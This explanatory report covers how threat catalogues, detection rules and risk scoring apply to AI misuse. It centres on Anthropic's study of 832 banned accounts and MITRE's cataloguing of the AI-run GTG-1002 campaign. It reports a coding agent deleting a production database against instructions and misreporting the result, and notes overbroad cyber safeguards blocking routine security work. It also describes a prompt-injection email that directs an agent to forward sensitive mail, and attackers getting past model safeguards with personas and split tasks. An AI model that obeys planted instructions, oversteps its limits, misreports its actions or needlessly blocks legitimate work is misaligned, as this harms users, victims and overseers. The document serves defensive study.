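# Security frameworks for classifying and detecting misuse by AI assistants and agents

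## Threat catalogues, detection rules and the kinds of AI misuse

Computer security teams keep shared catalogues of how intruders behave and write rules to detect that behaviour. A catalogue, or threat taxonomy, sorts hostile behaviour into named and numbered categories so that different teams can report the same technique under the same number. A detection rule raises an alert or blocks an action when recorded events on a computer or network meet a set condition. Security teams now apply both tools to AI assistants, which are language-model systems that answer users' requests in conversation, and to AI agents, which are language-model systems that act through tools, for example by running commands, browsing or editing files.

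Misuse of an AI means harmful or forbidden use of its abilities. It can happen without anyone intending it, and responders need to know early who or what was at fault.

### Who is at fault

Sometimes the attacker is the user. MITRE, the American research organisation that maintains the best-known catalogue of attacks, added one such case in October 2026. Its release notes, *Updates* (2026), list an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

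In other cases the user has done nothing wrong and an outsider hijacks the agent. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes an email whose hidden instructions direct the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker's involvement. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, in July 2025 a coding agent deleted a production database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything, and then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible.

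Outsiders usually hijack an agent through prompt injection. They plant text in a web page, document or email that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. This works because the system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The Frontier Model Forum also uses the term for direct prompt injection, where the user types the overriding instructions into the system, so the term alone does not show whether an outsider or the user is at fault.

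Identifying who or what is at fault matters because the remedies differ. Banning a malicious user's account does not help an honest user whose agent has read a poisoned email. Limiting the agent to email from trusted senders helps with that problem, but does not stop an agent from ignoring a code freeze. Cisco's taxonomy separates hijacking from overstepping for this reason. It classifies a case as hijacking if someone can identify an external instruction that introduced the new goal, whether from a user, a tool's response or a poisoned document. Otherwise, the agent is considered to have changed course on its own. A hijacked agent can therefore be misclassified as overstepping if nobody finds the planted text.

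Official documents on agent security often leave out people's misuse of agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, asked for comment on adversarial attacks, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten a system, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. It expressly excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum excludes this too. In these documents, "agent security" therefore covers agents that are hijacked or that overstep their authority.

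### How ATT&CK is built

MITRE ATT&CK, the most widely used catalogue of techniques seen in real intrusions, grew out of research on detection. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it began in 2013 in a project called FMX, where researchers wanted to catch intruders already at work in a Windows network. They relied on telemetry, a computer's record of events such as programs starting and opening files. To test whether their sensors detected intruders, they needed a common list of what intruders do.

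The list is organized into levels. A tactic is the intruder's goal at one stage, such as gaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping the credentials stored on a machine. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, such as dumping credentials from the Local Security Authority secrets, a protected store in Windows. MITRE also records procedures, the specific things intruders have done in real cases. One procedure can involve several techniques. For example, an intruder who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into the process that holds the credentials has carried out one procedure and at least three techniques or sub-techniques. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some of them.

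Since October 2025 the catalogue has had a more structured defensive side, whose links MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* sets out. A detection strategy describes how to detect one particular technique. It usually points to between one and three analytics, each of which holds the detection logic for one platform, such as Windows or Linux, and names the logs that this logic needs. MITRE gives these sizes for the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, as of October 2026:

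| Level | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Credential access | 15 |
| Technique | Dumping credentials | 227 |
| Sub-technique | Dumping them from the Local Security Authority secrets | 479 |
| Detection strategy | Detecting attempts to list a system's users | 703 |
| Analytic | The Windows version of that strategy | 1,770 |

MITRE's catalogue had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split one of them in two. It has 703 detection strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so almost every entry comes with a suggested method of detection, with about two and a half analytics each. A security team still has to turn each analytic into a working rule for its own machines and logs.

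MITRE compiles its ATT&CK catalogue mainly from published incident reports and revises it twice a year. It also uses some published research on new techniques that resemble what intruders already do. ATT&CK therefore mostly records behaviour that somebody has already detected and reported. A companion catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, records techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

### One event, from record to decision

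The Windows program whoami prints the name of the account that runs it. Administrators' scripts call it routinely, and intruders run it after breaking in to learn which account they have captured and what it can do. Suppose a scheduled maintenance script starts whoami.exe on a company server at three in the morning, under the powerful account that Windows reserves for the system itself.

The server's monitoring software writes a record of the new process: its name, the time, the account, and its parent, meaning the program that started it. (The chain of parents is the process lineage.) The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for records of this kind. Simplified into pseudocode, Elastic's *Whoami Process Activity* comes to this:

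```
WHEN  a program starts on a Windows computer
IF    the program is whoami.exe
AND   (  (the account is a system account
          AND the launch matches no known exception)
         OR the parent is one of five listed programs,
            such as a web server's worker process  )
THEN  raise an alert of low severity
      label it: tactic Discovery,
                technique T1033, System Owner/User Discovery
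```

The maintenance script meets the condition because it runs under a system account and matches no exception. An analyst receives the alert, tagged T1033. Elastic advises the analyst to check the process lineage for unknown programs, whether the account should be doing this, and whether there were other alerts on the same user or machine in the past 48 hours. The analyst finds only the script and closes the alert. The guidance allows this because looking around a system is not malicious in itself when it happens in isolation.

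T1033 was still the correct label, because the script did look up the system's user, which is the behavior T1033 refers to. The label does not show whether an intrusion was under way. The detection rule narrowed that question, and the analyst settled it.

Classification can also come after detection. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorted the activity of 832 accounts into ATT&CK categories. Anthropic had already banned them for malicious cyber activity, so the labels alone do not measure how well ATT&CK would have helped to find the accounts.

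### What the provider sees and what the defender sees

The whoami rule works on the processes, files and network traffic that a computer's defender can see. MITRE's *Analytics* lists hundreds of signs in this kind of data, such as someone copying sensitive files into a temporary folder and then compressing them, a common step before theft. Some network records, like those MITRE's *Network Traffic Flow* (2021) describes, hold addresses, ports, times and data volumes but not the full content of the traffic.

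The company that provides the AI sees the prompts, the model's replies and the tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run a command or open a file. Guru and colleagues worked from activity in Anthropic's chat product, coding agent and programming interface. An investigator with these records can sometimes read the user's intention in the user's own words, which no process log contains. But the investigator may see someone build working malware and never learn whether anyone used it. Guru and colleagues say their scoring has to handle such cases.

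When an agent runs whoami, the provider has the conversation that led up to the command, the tool call, and the output returned to the model. The defender has a process called whoami.exe, started by a command shell that the agent's program launched. If the user had asked why a folder refused to open, the defender cannot see that question. If the command leaves another program running after the session ends, the defender can see it, but the provider probably cannot.

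The AI provider can usually judge who is at fault better than the defender can, because the user's request and any planted text both pass through the model's input. The defender can find the same trace, such as a deleted database, whether the cause was a malicious user, a hijacked agent or an overeager agent.

The division is looser in practice. A business that deploys an agent can keep its own log of tool calls. The Frontier Model Forum identifies the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tools, as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. Whoever runs the harness can see part of what falls on each side of the division.

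### Why most alerts can be false

Misuse is rare among the events a detector examines, wherever the detector sits, and this limits how far anyone can trust its alerts. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are misuse, and its detector catches 99% of the misuse but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. The detector flags 99 sessions correctly and produces 9,999 false positives, or alerts on harmless activity. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%.

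Write *p* for the share of sessions that are misuse, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)*·f*)

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, harmless sessions make up most of the denominator unless *f* is tiny. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, false alerts fall to about 100 and precision rises to about 50%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert.

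The argument is old in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, by Stefan Axelsson (1999) of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, begins with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, the frequency of the disease in the whole population.

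Axelsson then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of real alarms drops to about 58%. With 100 false alarms a day, it falls to about 2%.

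Those inputs were assumptions, and Axelsson called the probabilities subjective. The conclusion holds even if they change a lot, because it depends only on intrusions being rare. The claims about people have less support. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the longer journal version, states that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Axelsson took this from research on the control of power stations, paper mills and the like, because nobody had run such experiments on computer intrusion alarms.

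A second detector can filter out false alerts, but it helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it reviewed the 10,098 alerts from the first example, with the same error rates as the first detector but independent errors. It would pass on 98 true alerts and about 100 false ones, bringing precision back near 50%. In practice, the errors are usually correlated. For example, a teacher preparing an exercise on malware will look suspicious to both detectors for the same reasons.

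### Tuning

Tuning means changing a rule, threshold or policy to reduce its errors. A policy here is a written statement of what an AI or its user may do. Rules can enforce a policy, and so can a classifier, which is a model that sorts content or actions as allowed or forbidden.

The history of Elastic's whoami rule is a typical example of the changes people make to detection rules. According to Elastic, early versions fired every time the program was launched. A later version narrowed the rule to system accounts and a handful of parent programs, and made exceptions for products with a legitimate reason to call whoami, including a Microsoft monitoring agent and a backup service. That version listed the system account's name in English, German and French, while the current one uses a wildcard. The current rule also excludes records from the logging tool Sysmon from the account check because,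 according to a comment in the rule, Sysmon always fills in the system account's identifier, which caused false positives.

Each of those edits is a line of text that a colleague can read, dispute or undo. MITRE expects security teams to make such local changes. Its *Behavioral Detection of User Discovery via Local and Remote Enumeration* (2025), the strategy that covers the whoami command, lists "mutable elements" under each analytic. On Windows, a team can adjust which parent programs count as suspicious, which users should not be running the command, and how close together in time two events must be to count as connected.

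An automated process tunes misuse detection using labelled examples and a performance score. It can change the threshold at which a classifier raises an alert, or retrain the classifier, which changes the model's parameters and leaves no edited text to inspect. It can also have a language model redraft the policy and keep whichever draft makes fewer errors on the examples. People can read the resulting policy, though no person chose its wording.

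Cisco writes a long specification for each category of AI failure, including hard cases and examples of what does and doesn't count, and a large language model can apply the whole specification to each decision. The same text is the reference for both detection and retraining. Cisco argues that no human annotator can keep such a detailed definition in mind, which is plausible, but the company gives no error rates.

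Both kinds of tuning involve a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Axelsson pointed out that making a pattern more general to catch more variants of an attack raises the risk of false alarms. Adding an exception reduces false alarms but can let attacks through. For example, if the whoami rule exempts a backup service, it won't detect an intruder who launches the command through that service.

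A well-tuned rule also becomes less accurate when normal behaviour changes. Axelsson warned designers against any condition with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity, including activity that did not yet exist when they wrote it, because a fixed policy cannot adapt. The early whoami rule could treat the command as unusual for anyone but engineers and their scripts, but the command becomes routine when a coding agent uses it to check its own account before each task.

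## Anthropic's classification of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

ATT&CK mostly records what intruders did to their victims. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues applied it to the requests that attackers had made to Claude, to find out which techniques people used the model for and which of those people deserved the most attention. Their counts answer the first question fairly clearly. The answer to the second depends on a risk score that Anthropic designed, and some of the conclusions look weaker given what goes into that score.

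### From account records to technique numbers

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. They are only some of the accounts it banned for such activity that year. The researchers chose the ones where they had enough detail about the malicious activity to map it onto ATT&CK.

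For each account, Anthropic summarized the activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to entries in version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 distinct techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. About 99% of the observations were in the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, and the rest were in the part for mobile devices.

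The researchers seem to have counted each technique once per account, since there are 16.7 observations per account on average and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, the counts don't distinguish a user who asked for one disguised script from a user who asked for hundreds.

A label can also mean either that an account had the model write code for a technique or that it had the model carry out the technique as an agent, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026). Anthropic shared an earlier cut of the data, covering 793 accounts, with Verizon, an American telecoms company, for this yearly study of data breaches. The label for process injection, which is running malicious code inside a legitimate program, may therefore mean that somebody asked for the code and never ran it, whereas in an intrusion report it means that somebody did it to a victim.

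### What people used the model for

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, including 560 (67%) that used it to develop malware. About 65% used it to disguise files, for example by encoding them or generating variants that antivirus signatures would miss, and about 55% used it to disable or get around security software. Defence evasion, the tactic that includes both of these, appeared in 84% of accounts.

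Far fewer people used the model inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others, and fewer than 12 used it with remote services such as SSH, which is used to log in to another computer. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact (damage such as destroying data) together made up 8.7% of all observations. Some techniques common in real intrusions were also relatively uncommon here, including attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts in Windows networks.

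Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. That may well be right, but the way Anthropic found the accounts could produce some of the same pattern. If Anthropic bans someone who is still writing malware, that account's record ends before they can ask Claude how to move through a network. A request for malware may also be easier to recognise as misuse than a command on a remote machine, which can look like ordinary administration.

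The most capable attackers may be missing from the data. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary from a law firm, points out that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models. Sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the firm thinks the data probably understates what they do.

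Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago, 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced and mature operation. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because an older intrusion report would have covered what the attackers did, while these labels also cover what they asked the model to write.

Verizon's analysts checked whether people were using AI for unusual techniques by counting how many of the known malicious programs and attack tools listed by MITRE use each technique in Anthropic's data. The median count was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques had a count of one or zero. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

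Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) also compared the data with Verizon's own records of incidents. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques that the accounts had researched for gaining initial access to a system. But phishing's share of break-ins at the victim organisations in Verizon's records had barely changed in several years, which suggests that AI help was not making phishing against companies more successful. This is one of the few comparisons between what people asked an AI for and what happened to victims. It is a loose comparison because Verizon's incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025 and overlap with Anthropic's data for only eight months. Verizon's analysts also could not measure fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might matter more.

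### How the risk score works

A count of techniques does not tell an investigator which account to look at first. For that, Anthropic developed the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100. The company's LLM ATT&CK Navigator, an interactive map of the catalogue, combines the technique labels with these scores. ARiES has three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
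| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's malicious intent is, technical sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, and attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the risk of the interface used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, from safety classifiers' scores and investigators' assessments |

Claude grades the user's technical sophistication from their prompts and tool use, considering factors such as the expertise required and whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf. The interface is also scored. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and the API (which lets other software call the model) score highest because both can automate actions. The total score places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

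Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of them fails. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, so that the score is still meaningful when one part is absent or unclear. In their two example scenarios, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself, and someone deliberately builds malware that has no known victim. Multiplication gives zero in both cases, even though a provider would want to know about them.

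Here is the first scenario with invented numbers and invented equal weights. Let intent be 0, the model's contribution 0.9 and impact 0.6, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
multiplied:   0 × 0.9 × 0.6        =  0
averaged:    (0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3   =  0.5, or 50 out of 100
```

Using the actual maximums of 35, 35 and 30 points makes little difference. If the Threat part were zero, the total would be 31.5 + 18, or 49.5.

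Adding the components also has a drawback. Suppose a second user has intent 1.0, gets a contribution of 0.5 from the model and has no known impact. That user also averages 50, so a determined criminal who got mediocre help ties with a careless experimenter who got very good help. An investigator has to look at the separate components to tell which of them to ban. Guru and colleagues describe a different trade-off, which is that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. "High-risk" in the study therefore means that an account scored highly on ARiES. Nobody has yet shown that high scorers go on to do more damage than low scorers.

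### What went with a high score

Security teams have often judged attackers by their technical sophistication and the number of techniques they use, but both were only weakly correlated with the ARiES score. The score already includes sophistication, so Guru and colleagues removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so sophistication accounts for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques had a similar correlation of 0.27.

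The most skilled users did not use many more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with about 16, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's summary of the study. The account with the maximum score of 100, which belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign known as GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

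Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk the researchers found. The 54 accounts that used the model for it had a mean risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832. Several other techniques that intruders use after breaking in, such as dumping credentials and installing web shells (scripts that let an intruder send commands to a web server), were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Common techniques such as spearphishing appeared at about the same rate among high-scoring and low-scoring accounts.

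The researchers conclude that an investigator learns more from which techniques someone uses a model for than from how many they use or how skilled they seem. This is a sensible working rule and fits the common view that an intruder inside a network is more urgent than someone still writing tools, but the statistics behind it are less solid than they look.

The link between lateral movement and risk may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This may only mean that accounts using these techniques have high average scores. But if the techniques themselves add points, or if investigators give a higher Impact score to anyone working inside a live network, then part of the link is built into the score. The researchers removed sophistication from the score before testing it,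 but describe no similar step for lateral movement.

The gap is also modest, at less than ten points on a 100-point scale. Fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in Verizon's subset, or at most seven, were in the high or critical tier, so most of the 54 were probably no higher than medium. The figure of three to five times for remote services is based on fewer than 12 accounts that used the model with that technique.

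The finding on interfaces has a similar problem to the one on lateral movement. Accounts that used only the chat product, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. But ARiES includes the interface in its score, and a chat user starts with fewer points than a Claude Code user. If the totals were still similar, either the interface carries little weight or the chat users scored higher on something else. Also, 80% of all the accounts had used Claude Code, which leaves few for comparison, and a real difference between small groups can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

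The weak correlation between skill and harm could partly come from how accounts entered the sample. If Anthropic notices some accounts because the user is plainly expert and others because the request is plainly harmful, it will miss unskilled users with mild requests. The unskilled users in the sample will then mostly be those who made very harmful requests, and skill will look less related to harm than it is among all users. An imprecise measure of skill would also weaken the correlation, and a person's skill is hard to grade from a session in which an AI did much of the work.

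Guru and colleagues answer one objection, that their high scores might simply reflect the sophistication grade, which is Claude's rating of skill. When they drop that grade, the top six accounts stay in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changes, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The grade therefore doesn't drive the ranking, but this test doesn't show whether the rest of the score tracks harm.

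Later cases give some support to the point about skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist using stolen API keys targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because small groups now run campaigns that used to need teams of specialists. The report covers the most notable and novel cases Anthropic found, which the company says are not typical misuse, so they show what unskilled or lone attackers can do but not how often they do it.

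The September cases fit less well with another claim from June. Guru and colleagues had expected that use of AI inside a network would stop being distinctive as more attackers took it up, and that the most dangerous attackers would then be distinguished by the software they built to let a model chain the stages of an attack together by itself. Their main evidence was GTG-1002. By September Anthropic was describing autonomy and harm as "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. Ranking cases by autonomy alone would have put those too low.

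### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. They also state that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but these figures cannot show that, because the share could rise while the number of attackers stayed flat and because the researchers had selected the accounts.

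People's uses of the model changed much less than the scores did. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Use shifted slightly towards work inside victims' networks. Account discovery (listing the accounts on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%, and automated data exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

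A small rise in scores can still move many accounts into a higher category. The average score for the year was 46.8, and between a third and just over half of all accounts were medium or above, so many probably scored close to the boundary. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points in both halves of the year (an invented figure), an increase of about 6 points in the average would raise the share of accounts at medium or above from 33.5% to 56.1%. Since so few accounts were high or critical, nearly all of the change must have been from low to medium.

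Better detection could explain some of it, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that they also saw more people, including those of low and moderate skill, asking for operational work inside networks, and that such requests used to come from a much smaller group. This supports their case because it is evidence of what users asked for and does not depend on the score. It does not fully answer the objection, since a detector that got better at recognising work inside networks would also catch more of those accounts.

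Changes in detection could also have affected the scores directly. Safety classifiers supply part of the Impact score, and Verizon mentions the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic used to rate accounts. New or more sensitive classifiers could therefore have raised the score for the same behaviour. A more capable model could also have raised it, because the Vulnerability part measures what the model can contribute. In that case the danger would really have increased, but because Anthropic had released a better model, not because its users had changed.

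Anthropic could separate these explanations by rescoring all the accounts from both halves of the year with one fixed set of classifiers. If the gap remained, changes in the classifiers could not explain the scores, though they might still have affected which accounts the company caught. Until somebody does this, the rise is good evidence that Anthropic was banning accounts it considered more worrying, and weaker evidence that attackers in general had become more dangerous. The September cases make the second conclusion plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how common such cases were.

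### Behaviour without a number

All 13,873 observations mapped to categories in ATT&CK. This is weak evidence that the catalogue covers AI misuse well, because the procedure made the result almost inevitable. The researchers matched techniques from each summary to ATT&CK entries, so behaviour with no entry would either get the nearest label or be left out of the count. They also included only accounts whose activity they could map.

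In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, the operators had Claude Code scan systems, steal credentials and decide for itself what to probe next. ATT&CK had technique numbers for the scanning and the theft but none for the decisions, so the campaign's ATT&CK mapping looks much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts.

One of Guru and colleagues' three main findings is that the catalogue lacks entries for an AI that runs a whole attack, changes course in real time and acts without human intervention. They propose new categories for such behaviour. They found the gap by closely examining their highest-scoring case. The 13,873 labels could not have revealed it, so they cannot be used to measure how common the missing behaviour is. Measuring that would require letting the people or models doing the labelling record when nothing in the catalogue fits, and counting how often they do.

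The same limit applies to Verizon's finding that rare techniques were scarce. Verizon notes that "rare" can refer only to uncommon entries within ATT&CK, since the data contains no techniques from outside it. The September cases offer a partial check, because Anthropic's investigators described them at length instead of reducing them to labels. The investigators also found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, but the work now took less time and labor. Individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, and some breaches took two or three hours.

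### What Anthropic changed

Based on the results, Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for the highest-risk users and expanded its probes to cover techniques associated with high ARiES scores. Probes are detectors that typically read a model's internal activity. Anthropic is also developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK does not describe well, such as an agent carrying out long sequences of steps without supervision.

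Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Other activities are useful to both attackers and defenders. For the riskier of these, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals keep using the models for defensive work.

The study included only accounts Anthropic had banned, so it could not show how much harmless work such measures would obstruct. Penetration testers, for example, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, also move from machine to machine.

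At least one test suggests that safeguards against cyber misuse also hinder legitimate work. Mishcon de Reya tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, which detect cybersecurity queries and pass them to a less capable model. The firm found the safeguards so broad that legitimate security professionals triggered them during routine work that would be of no use to an attacker.

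## How MITRE changed its intrusion catalogue to record AI-run attacks

GTG-1002, the espionage campaign with the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study, also appears in ATT&CK as C0062. Anthropic and MITRE each broke the attack down into techniques, but neither list shows that an AI agent did most of the work, which is what made the attack unusual. Anthropic wants new categories for this kind of behaviour. MITRE has added some techniques that involve AI, but it recorded most of what the agent did under existing techniques.

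### One campaign, two lists of techniques

According to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a group probably linked to China used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government in September 2025. People chose the targets, broke the attacks into small tasks, and used invented personas and carefully worded prompts to get past the model's safeguards. Claude Code agents then did most of the tactical work. They looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected credentials and sorted through the data they found. People stepped back in at important points. For example, an operator read and approved Claude Code's summary of what it had collected before any data was stolen.

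Guru and colleagues describe how the attackers ran Claude Code on a machine set up for security testing. They connected it to ordinary open-source testing tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking a model to other software. Claude could run a tool, read the result and decide what to try next.

MITRE gave the campaign 26 technique labels. Four of them show the range:

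| Label | What MITRE recorded |
|---|---|
| T1595.002, Vulnerability Scanning | Claude Code scanned the targets' systems for possible weaknesses |
| T1552.001, Credentials In Files | It took authentication certificates from configuration files |
| T1119, Automated Collection | It collected and processed large amounts of data without human direction |
| T1683, Generate Content | It wrote documentation of the attack at every phase |

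MITRE also publishes the list as a layer file, which its Navigator software displays as coloured cells on a map of the catalogue. In MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, each of the 26 labels has a score of 1, meaning that the technique occurred. The file has no field for the order of the steps, the time between them, or whether a person or a model chose them. MITRE's written summary mentions "minimal human involvement", but software that compares campaigns by technique number can't use that phrase.

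Some of the labels fit loosely. Automated Collection comes closest to describing autonomy, but a simple script that copies every spreadsheet on a disk would get the same label. MITRE put the servers that coordinated the attackers' tools under Compromise Infrastructure, a technique for taking over other people's systems, although it notes only that the attackers operated dedicated servers. Generate Content is mainly for material that deceives people, such as phishing messages and fake personas, but here it covers the agent's own working notes. No entry matched the orchestration exactly, so the people who mapped the campaign used the nearest ones.

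Anthropic's list has 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while MITRE's has 26 techniques. One of MITRE's 26, Generate Content, did not exist in the version of the catalogue Anthropic used, so the lists share at most 25 techniques, and at least five of Anthropic's are missing from MITRE's. Guru and colleagues name three of the missing techniques: logging in to other machines over SSH, exploiting remote services, and archiving collected data.

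The first two of those belong to lateral movement, the strongest marker of high risk in Anthropic's study. MITRE mentions lateral movement in its summary of the campaign, but none of the 26 technique labels it assigned falls under that tactic. This may be because Anthropic had its own records of the campaign, while MITRE worked mainly from the report Anthropic published in November 2025. A team that searched MITRE's technique labels for lateral movement would not find the best-known AI-run intrusion.

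### The AI techniques that MITRE has added

The oldest of the relevant entries is T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence, which covers attackers obtaining access to AI tools. It groups together very different uses, listing GTG-1002 beside Contagious Interview, a group that appears to have used AI to make images and other content, and LazyWiper, a destructive program whose nonsensical code comments suggest that a language model wrote it. All three have the same number, so a reader can tell from it that AI was involved but learns very little about how much the AI did.

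MITRE warns that much of this activity happens outside the target organisation's view, and advises defenders to look for the results, such as phishing. This advice is reasonable for an attacker who uses a chatbot at home, but it fits another of MITRE's examples badly. The Russian group APT28 has used malware called LAMEHUG, which can query a language model for commands to run on a computer it has already infected. If the infected computer sends the query itself, the victim's network records may show a connection to an AI service.

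Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, added two more entries. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes T1682, in which attackers ask public AI services about possible targets. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used language models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts to target with phishing messages. The entry dates from March 2026, but one of the two reports MITRE cites, by Microsoft, came out in February 2024. MITRE again says defenders will struggle to see the activity and suggests looking for later stages of the attack, such as the break-in.

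T1683, Generate Content, has one sub-technique for written material and another for audio, images and video. It does not require AI, because attackers may also write the material by hand or commission it from others, according to *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with companies. Malicious code does not count as content and stays under Develop Capabilities.

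The same version added a technique that covers the use of invisible characters to hide malicious content in files or text, including prompt injections in emails and documents that look harmless to a human reader. Defenders have a better chance of catching this than a conversation with a chatbot, because the text arrives in the target's own mailbox, where a filter can look for it.

Version 20 was released on 13 October 2026. MITRE describes its AI additions to the Enterprise part as "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". That part grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques across all subjects between versions 19 and 20, so the AI additions are probably few. The number of tactics stayed at 15. Anthropic had asked for something that cuts across the tactics, but the new entries are ordinary techniques filed under existing tactics.

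Version 20 also added the campaign against the Mexican government. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises an investigation by Gambit Security. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to attack nine government organisations, and stole hundreds of millions of citizen records. The attacker used the models throughout, to do reconnaissance, run commands, work on exploits and analyse the stolen data.

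Gambit held back its full report to give the victims time to respond, then published it on 10 April 2026. Version 19 of the catalogue came out 18 days later without the campaign, which was added in the next version, six months after that. By then the attack had been over for about eight months. This delay matters little for a historical record, but defenders who wait for the catalogue to describe new AI-run attacks will be well behind the attackers.

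### Does orchestration need its own category?

Guru and colleagues propose "cross-cutting" categories, whereas ATT&CK files its techniques under tactics. Orchestration is a way of pursuing every tactic's goal at once, so it doesn't fit naturally under any one tactic. Anthropic was discussing the problem with MITRE when the study came out in June 2026.

The opposing view is that AI changes the speed and cost of an attack but not the underlying actions. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, attributes this view to MITRE, which focuses on behaviour rather than particular tools. MITRE's own entries are consistent with this view. The Generate Content entry, for instance, defines the behaviour as producing the material and treats AI as one of several ways to do so.

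This approach is practical because defenders write rules for actions, and an action usually leaves the same record whether a person or an AI chose it. A login with a stolen password, for example, looks the same in either case. If MITRE added a separate technique for each tool that could perform an action, the catalogue would grow with every new product while the rules stayed much the same.

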